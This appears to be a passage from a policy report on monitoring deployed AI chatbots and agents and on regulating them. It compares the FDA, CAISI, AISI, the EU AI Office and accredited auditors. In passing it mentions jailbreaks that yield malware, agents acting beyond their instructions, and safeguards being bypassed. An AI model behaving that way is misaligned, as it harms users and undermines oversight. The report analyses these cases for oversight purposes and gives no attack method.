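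| **Agent acting beyond its instructions** | Logs of the agent's actions, or a complaint from an affected outsider | Replaying the task in a closed copy of its environment | Review of a random sample of tasks |

Repeating a conversation can show why a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but investigators need medical records to learn whether the user fell ill.

Slow harms are especially hard to detect from single conversations. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that one-off tests of a chatbot's answers can't detect dependence, because it builds up over months. It suggests measuring how long people's sessions last, how hard they find it to stop, and how their time with AI compares with their time with other people. Company records can help with the first two, but the third requires asking users. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and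 loneliness wouldn't show which caused the other. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a version that encourages breaks and comparing them with other users over several months.

A random rollout also helps detect faults after an update. If the company gives the new version to a random 1% of users, it can compare their reports and records with everyone else's over the same days. News coverage and flu season would affect both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference.

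Failures per conversation is a poor measure for agents, because one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions. Companies should measure failures per task and separately record how many outside people or organizations each failure affected. The user may see only a successful result and have nothing to report.

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose testers find a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write working malware. Six months later, nobody has reported an attack that used it. There are several possible explanations:

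| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Criminals haven't used the jailbreak | Six months of company logs contain no similar prompts |
| Criminals used it, but nobody connected the damage with the chatbot | Similar prompts appear in the logs, and matching code appears in real attacks |
| The malware gives criminals little extra help | In an experiment, people with the chatbot do no better than people with only ordinary tools |
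| The testers counted harmless output as dangerous | Independent experts run the code and find that it doesn't work |

Red-team exercises rarely test the third explanation. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), they usually stop once harmful content appears and don't measure what people could have done without the AI. The fourth explanation is also realistic. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harmfulness to identical outputs. The choice of method changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked safer. The experiment covered only two models and two kinds of attack, but its results are a good reason to check how success is defined before comparing results across exercises.

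A lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. If each attack has a 1% chance of producing a report, 100 attacks would produce none about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With no reports, investigators could be 95% confident only that there had been fewer than about 300 attacks. If the chance of a report is 0.1%, that limit rises to about 3,000.

A regulator doesn't always have to settle which explanation is right before acting. If the likely harm from the jailbreak is an embarrassing answer, the regulator can wait for more evidence. If the jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people, the regulator should require a repair at once, because the first incident may cause those deaths.

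The opposite conflict occurs when users report harm but expert testers can't reproduce it. Kaur shows that the value of a failed attempt depends on how well the testers can tell a dangerous system from an acceptable one. Suppose a team would find a serious problem in 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly report one in 10% of acceptable systems. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine:

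(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.11

Suppose a red team would report a problem in 90% of systems that have a particular fault and in 85% of acceptable systems. If it reports no problem, the odds that the system has the fault fall by only a third. The agency can estimate the first rate by giving the team a system known to have the fault. It should count a whole testing campaign as one attempt, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, hasn't run 100 independent tests.

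Reports and usage records can also give conflicting results for years when a risk is small. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew an early rotavirus vaccine that had caused a dangerous bowel blockage in about 1 in 10,000 infants. Its two main successors were each tested in trials of more than 60,000 infants, and these found no such link, according to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*.

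By September 2007, US officials had received 160 reports of the blockage after one of the new vaccines. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* says the overall rate looked normal, but cases clustered in the first week after vaccination. Two studies of American health records then found no increased risk. *Childhood Intussusception* says later studies in other countries found 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants for both vaccines.

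That is about as rare as the chatbot fault in the example above. If half of the infants in a trial of 60,000 received the vaccine, a risk of 2 in 100,000 would cause less than one extra case on average, so it is not surprising that the trial found no added risk. The timing of the reports pointed to a problem that was not visible in the total. An AI regulator should check whether reports cluster in the days after an update, even if the monthly total looks normal.

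## Who could run the system, and with what powers

A regulator that finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot still has to get it fixed. Until 2007 the FDA had trouble doing this with drugs already on sale. It could try to take a drug off the market, but it mostly had to bargain with the manufacturer for anything milder. Changing the Vioxx label after the VIGOR trial results took 22 months, partly because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

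### What the FDA can order

The 2007 law behind Sentinel also let the FDA order a company to change a drug's label or to study the drug after approval. For a label change, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object, and talks can last another 30 days unless the FDA extends them. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to submit the change. Without an extension or appeal, the process takes at most about 90 days.

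The FDA can order a study only if it finds that side-effect reports and active surveillance won't answer the question, and a clinical trial only if a simpler study won't. An AI regulator could likewise start with complaints and usage records, and order an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen users a version that encourages breaks, only if those records didn't answer the question.

Companies often finish these studies late or not at all. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies that companies took on in 2009 and 2010, some because the FDA ordered them and some by agreement. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%, though some of the unfinished studies were still on schedule. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is $10 million in a single proceeding, which is small for a company whose drug earns $1 billion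 a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for an AI company with a turnover of $20 billion.

Removing a drug can take even longer. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, which was supposed to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker run another trial. The results came in 2019 and showed no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company fought it, and the agency ended approval in April 2023. The US health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard, but has almost never done so.

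Fees from drug companies cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The fees pay for staff that Congress might not have funded, but the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years and promises to meet review deadlines in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Until 2002 the agency couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval.

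A fee on AI companies could avoid both problems. Congress could set the fee as a share of revenue, reserve the money for work after release, and promise the companies nothing in return.

### CAISI's agreements and the June order

The US has no comparable regulator for AI. The closest is CAISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover assessment after release as well as before.

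By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models helps show what they could do if misused, but reveals much less about the versions customers use. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned products already in use.

Four weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes its testing program, in which agencies create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

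An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order expressly rules out any mandatory license or approval before release. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump says the United States leads in AI partly because it has refused to burden the industry with regulation.

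The testing program addresses few of the harms discussed so far because it concerns hacking ability before release. A chatbot that tells patients to stop taking their medicine would pass. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* had already raised this objection in response to early reports of the plan, quoting CAISI's own study on the importance of monitoring after release.

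### A secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

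There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, but those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who decides that a model is too dangerous, by what standard, and what happens next. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case called secrecy about such matters "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much influence the companies have. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's role in writing the framework. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the delay and softer wording of the June order support a common view that technology executives can hold up White House policy. That is an inference from the timing, but publishing the framework would make it easier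 to check.

### What happened to CAISI's reports

On June 9, Amrith Ramkumar, citing unnamed sources, reported in The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was meant to last while agencies carried out the executive order, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind it. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

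Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He pointed out that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

Despite the pause, CAISI and Britain's AISI published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, cited that assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary, but complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

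The same story reports that the center has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect the findings, while others think the center might gain influence and money.

It needs more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. At $300,000 a year per specialist, including equipment, that would pay for about 33 people. CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

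The center's recent history shows how hard it is to find a director who is both expert and independent. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, after four days. Khanna writes that many people blame the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Burns's successor resigned in July. Many of the people who understand the leading models have worked for the companies that make them, so a ban on hiring them would leave an agency short of expertise. A better rule would bar new staff from working on a former employer's products for a year or two and require them to sell their shares.

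### A withdrawal without a written rule

Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the administration also forced Anthropic to disable a new model in June over security concerns. This appears to be the same episode in which officials cut off access to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards. The government had the product withdrawn from users even though it had just ruled out mandatory licensing.

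The government can therefore act quickly when it wants to. But without a published standard, a company can't tell what would lead to such an order, and the public can't tell whether the government would treat another company the same way. A president could also use the threat of withdrawal to punish a company for unrelated reasons. A law that stated the grounds for withdrawal and allowed a prompt appeal would give companies more protection than they have now, but it would also give the government more formal power.

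### What the new Congress could do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and even part of the technology industry wants legislation. People at Chamber of Progress, an industry group, hope for more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

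Congressional committees can act without the president's signature. They can hold hearings, call CAISI's former directors as witnesses and subpoena the secret framework, though the administration may fight a subpoena in court. They can also ask GAO to repeat its covert tests every few months. GAO works for Congress, so the White House could not order it to stop publishing.

Some Republicans might support a law too. Budd's letter is one sign, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that Republican Mike Rounds joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety. Restoring CAISI's right to publish would be a modest first step.

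### Britain depends on permission

AISI has more money than CAISI and has published more about how well safeguards work. But it has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so it relies on companies' goodwill for early access.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources. Kelly (2026) summarizes Politico's report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The companies launched the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on September 22. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

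A British law requiring access might not have solved the problem, since the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Britain could refuse to let a company sell an untested model, but that would also deprive British users of it.

The dispute matters less for testing after release, because AISI can open an ordinary account and test a product on the first day it is on sale in Britain. It does lose the early warning, the versions without safeguards, and the internal records that help explain a failure. Britain could require those records as a condition of selling a product there, without asking for the model before its American launch. The two governments, which have already worked together on Kimi K3, could also agree to test at the same time.

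### What the EU's AI Office can order

The EU has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024) describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. **Request information.** The Office can demand the documents it needs to judge whether a developer is following the Act.
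2. **Evaluate the model.** It can test a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Act also lets it appoint outside experts to do this and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Require action.** It can tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and where necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls the last group "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a possible systemic risk, so an investigation can start without a report from a company.

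The Office's reported actions so far, including its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, have been requests for information. It is too early to know whether it would order a popular model off the market, or how long that would take if the company went to court.

The powers also leave a gap for general chatbots. Suppose the AI Office learns that a chatbot has told a few thousand people to stop taking their medicine. The Office can act on a breach of the Act or a systemic risk, but this may be neither. It also supervises chatbots made by the same company as the underlying model, but the Act imposes few duties on an ordinary chatbot beyond telling people that they are talking to a machine. National authorities have broad powers over high-risk systems, including ordering a recall and, under certain conditions, accessing source code. But those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest,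 and a general chatbot may not count as high-risk.

The Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. A separate agency with its own budget would have less reason to go easy on a European company, or to be especially hard on an American one during a trade dispute.

### Paying auditors without letting companies choose them

A government can also require companies to hire outside testers. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. How well they work will depend a lot on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see.

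Private certification of medical devices in Europe has failed to catch fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. A private certifier paid by PIP had inspected the company for years and gave notice before its visits. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the company unannounced after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

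Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

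The same arrangement could be used for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund testers, because companies currently produce the safety evidence themselves or choose the vendors who do. GAO's covert tests are an exception. Developers could pay into a fund, and the clearinghouse could assign each developer a tester and recheck a sample of the results.

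Randomly assigning testers will be harder for AI than for pollution. Measuring smoke from a chimney is routine, but few organizations can test a leading model well, and some of them also sell services to its developer. The clearinghouse would have to exclude those with a conflict of interest, which might leave two or three candidates. It could begin with simpler work, such as checking that the live product matches the version the company tested, while it trains more testers for the difficult work.

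### The case for each approach

Supporters of voluntary national-security testing can fairly say that it already exists. Five leading developers have agreed to give CAISI access, and its testers can work in classified settings that a university or consultancy usually can't use. When CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, without an order or a lawsuit. A legal duty might make companies more cautious, with lawyers rather than engineers deciding what the testers see. Congress would also struggle to write rules that still made sense after two years of AI progress.

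But voluntary cooperation is most likely to fail when the government most needs it, because a company has little reason to supply records showing that it ignored a danger. Most American railroads never joined NASA's voluntary reporting program. CAISI has had much more success getting the leading AI developers to cooperate, but any of them could withdraw.

The case for mandatory duties under a regulator rests on this problem. A regulator can require the same information from every large company, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to one that hides its faults. It can also compel a search of usage records, within the privacy limits described earlier, and require repairs. The FDA's history shows that legal powers aren't enough without staff to follow up on late studies and penalties that cost companies more than they gain by delaying.

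Supporters of accredited testers point first to the government's shortage of staff. A testing company can match the salaries AI developers pay, and several testers can try different methods on the same product. Testers outside government are also harder for a president to silence. But they can't compel a company to share its logs, and if every company can find a lenient tester, certification is weak evidence that a product is safe.

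The table compares the three approaches in their usual forms.

| | Voluntary security testing | Duties under a regulator | Accredited testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Deep, for as long as the company agrees | Whatever the law allows, including usage records | Ordinary accounts, unless a law or contract gives more |
| **Independence** | Companies can leave, and politicians can control the results | Depends on its funding and how its head is appointed | Poor if the company chooses and pays |
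| **Staff** | Experts with security clearances, but few of them | Hundreds of specialists on government pay | Market salaries, but a small pool of experts |
| **Speed** | Can start at once | Slow to set up, then fast if it has emergency powers | Days or weeks for each product |
| **Secrecy** | Protects dangerous details, but can also hide failures | Can publish findings and keep methods secret | Depends on the contract |
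| **Cost to small firms** | Almost nothing | High unless the law exempts them | High if every firm must buy an audit |
| **Open-weight and foreign models** | Can test any model that it can download | Can also act against companies and hosts within its territory | Can test any model that it can download |
| **Fix or withdrawal** | Can only ask | Can order it | Can publish a warning or refuse a certificate |

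Of the three, only a regulator can reliably get records from an unwilling company and order a repair, so the other two can't replace it. But it could hire accredited testers to check for ordinary consumer harms and rely on security agencies to test for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. In Europe, the AI Office can already do something like this because it has the power to appoint outside experts.

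The regulator should publish its own findings, even if the security agencies keep theirs classified. It would be harder to silence if its head had a fixed term and the law required it to publish a report on each product within, say, 60 days of a test, with an independent reviewer deciding what to remove.

### Small companies

Suppose an outside audit costs $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, but 20% for a startup with $5 million. Requiring both to buy the audit would mostly protect the large company from competition.

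Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. A small company that offers an AI companion to two million children may deserve more attention than a large one that sells accounting software. The law could require every company with a public chatbot to accept reports of harm and keep a record of its system versions, which costs little. It could reserve audits for companies with high revenue or many users in a sensitive group. The regulator could pay for a small company's audit from the industry fund. If the companies covered had $80 billion in combined revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise $80 million a year, roughly the budget of AISI.

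### Open-weight and foreign models

A developer in another country may ignore a regulator's questions. If the developer sells a product locally, the regulator can fine it or block sales. If it only publishes the weights, the regulator can still test a downloaded copy, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, but no one can recall all the other copies.

The regulator can act against companies that offer an open-weight model to others. If testers find that the model readily helps with cyberattacks, the regulator could require cloud companies to add a filter or stop hosting that version, and could warn businesses that run it themselves. This would protect many ordinary customers but do almost nothing to stop a criminal with a private copy. Testing before the weights are published is therefore much more important for these models than for a chatbot that the company can change at any time.

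Restricting open-weight models also hurts researchers, who use them to study safety without asking a developer's permission, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a large one. Before restricting one, a regulator should need evidence that the model adds a serious danger beyond what people can already do with other models.

### Ordering a repair

The FDA often has to choose between adding a warning to a drug's label and withdrawing the drug from the market. An AI regulator would have more options, because a company can change part of a product in hours. If web search causes most of a chatbot's bad medical advice, the regulator could order the company to turn off search for medical questions. If an update caused the fault, the regulator could order the company to restore the previous version. OpenAI did this voluntarily with GPT-4o in about a day.

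Ordering a company to restore an older version can also do harm. The older version may have a security flaw that the update repaired, and a hospital may have built its software around the newer version. Unless people are in immediate danger, the regulator should ask the company to propose the safest quick repair before choosing one itself. It should also retest the product after the repair.

A 90-day process like the FDA's is too slow when a chatbot may be giving thousands of people dangerous advice each week. One option is to let the regulator issue an emergency order that expires after 14 days unless the regulator convinces a judge to extend it. The company could challenge the order from the first day but would have to obey it in the meantime. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so the public could check whether it treated companies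 consistently.
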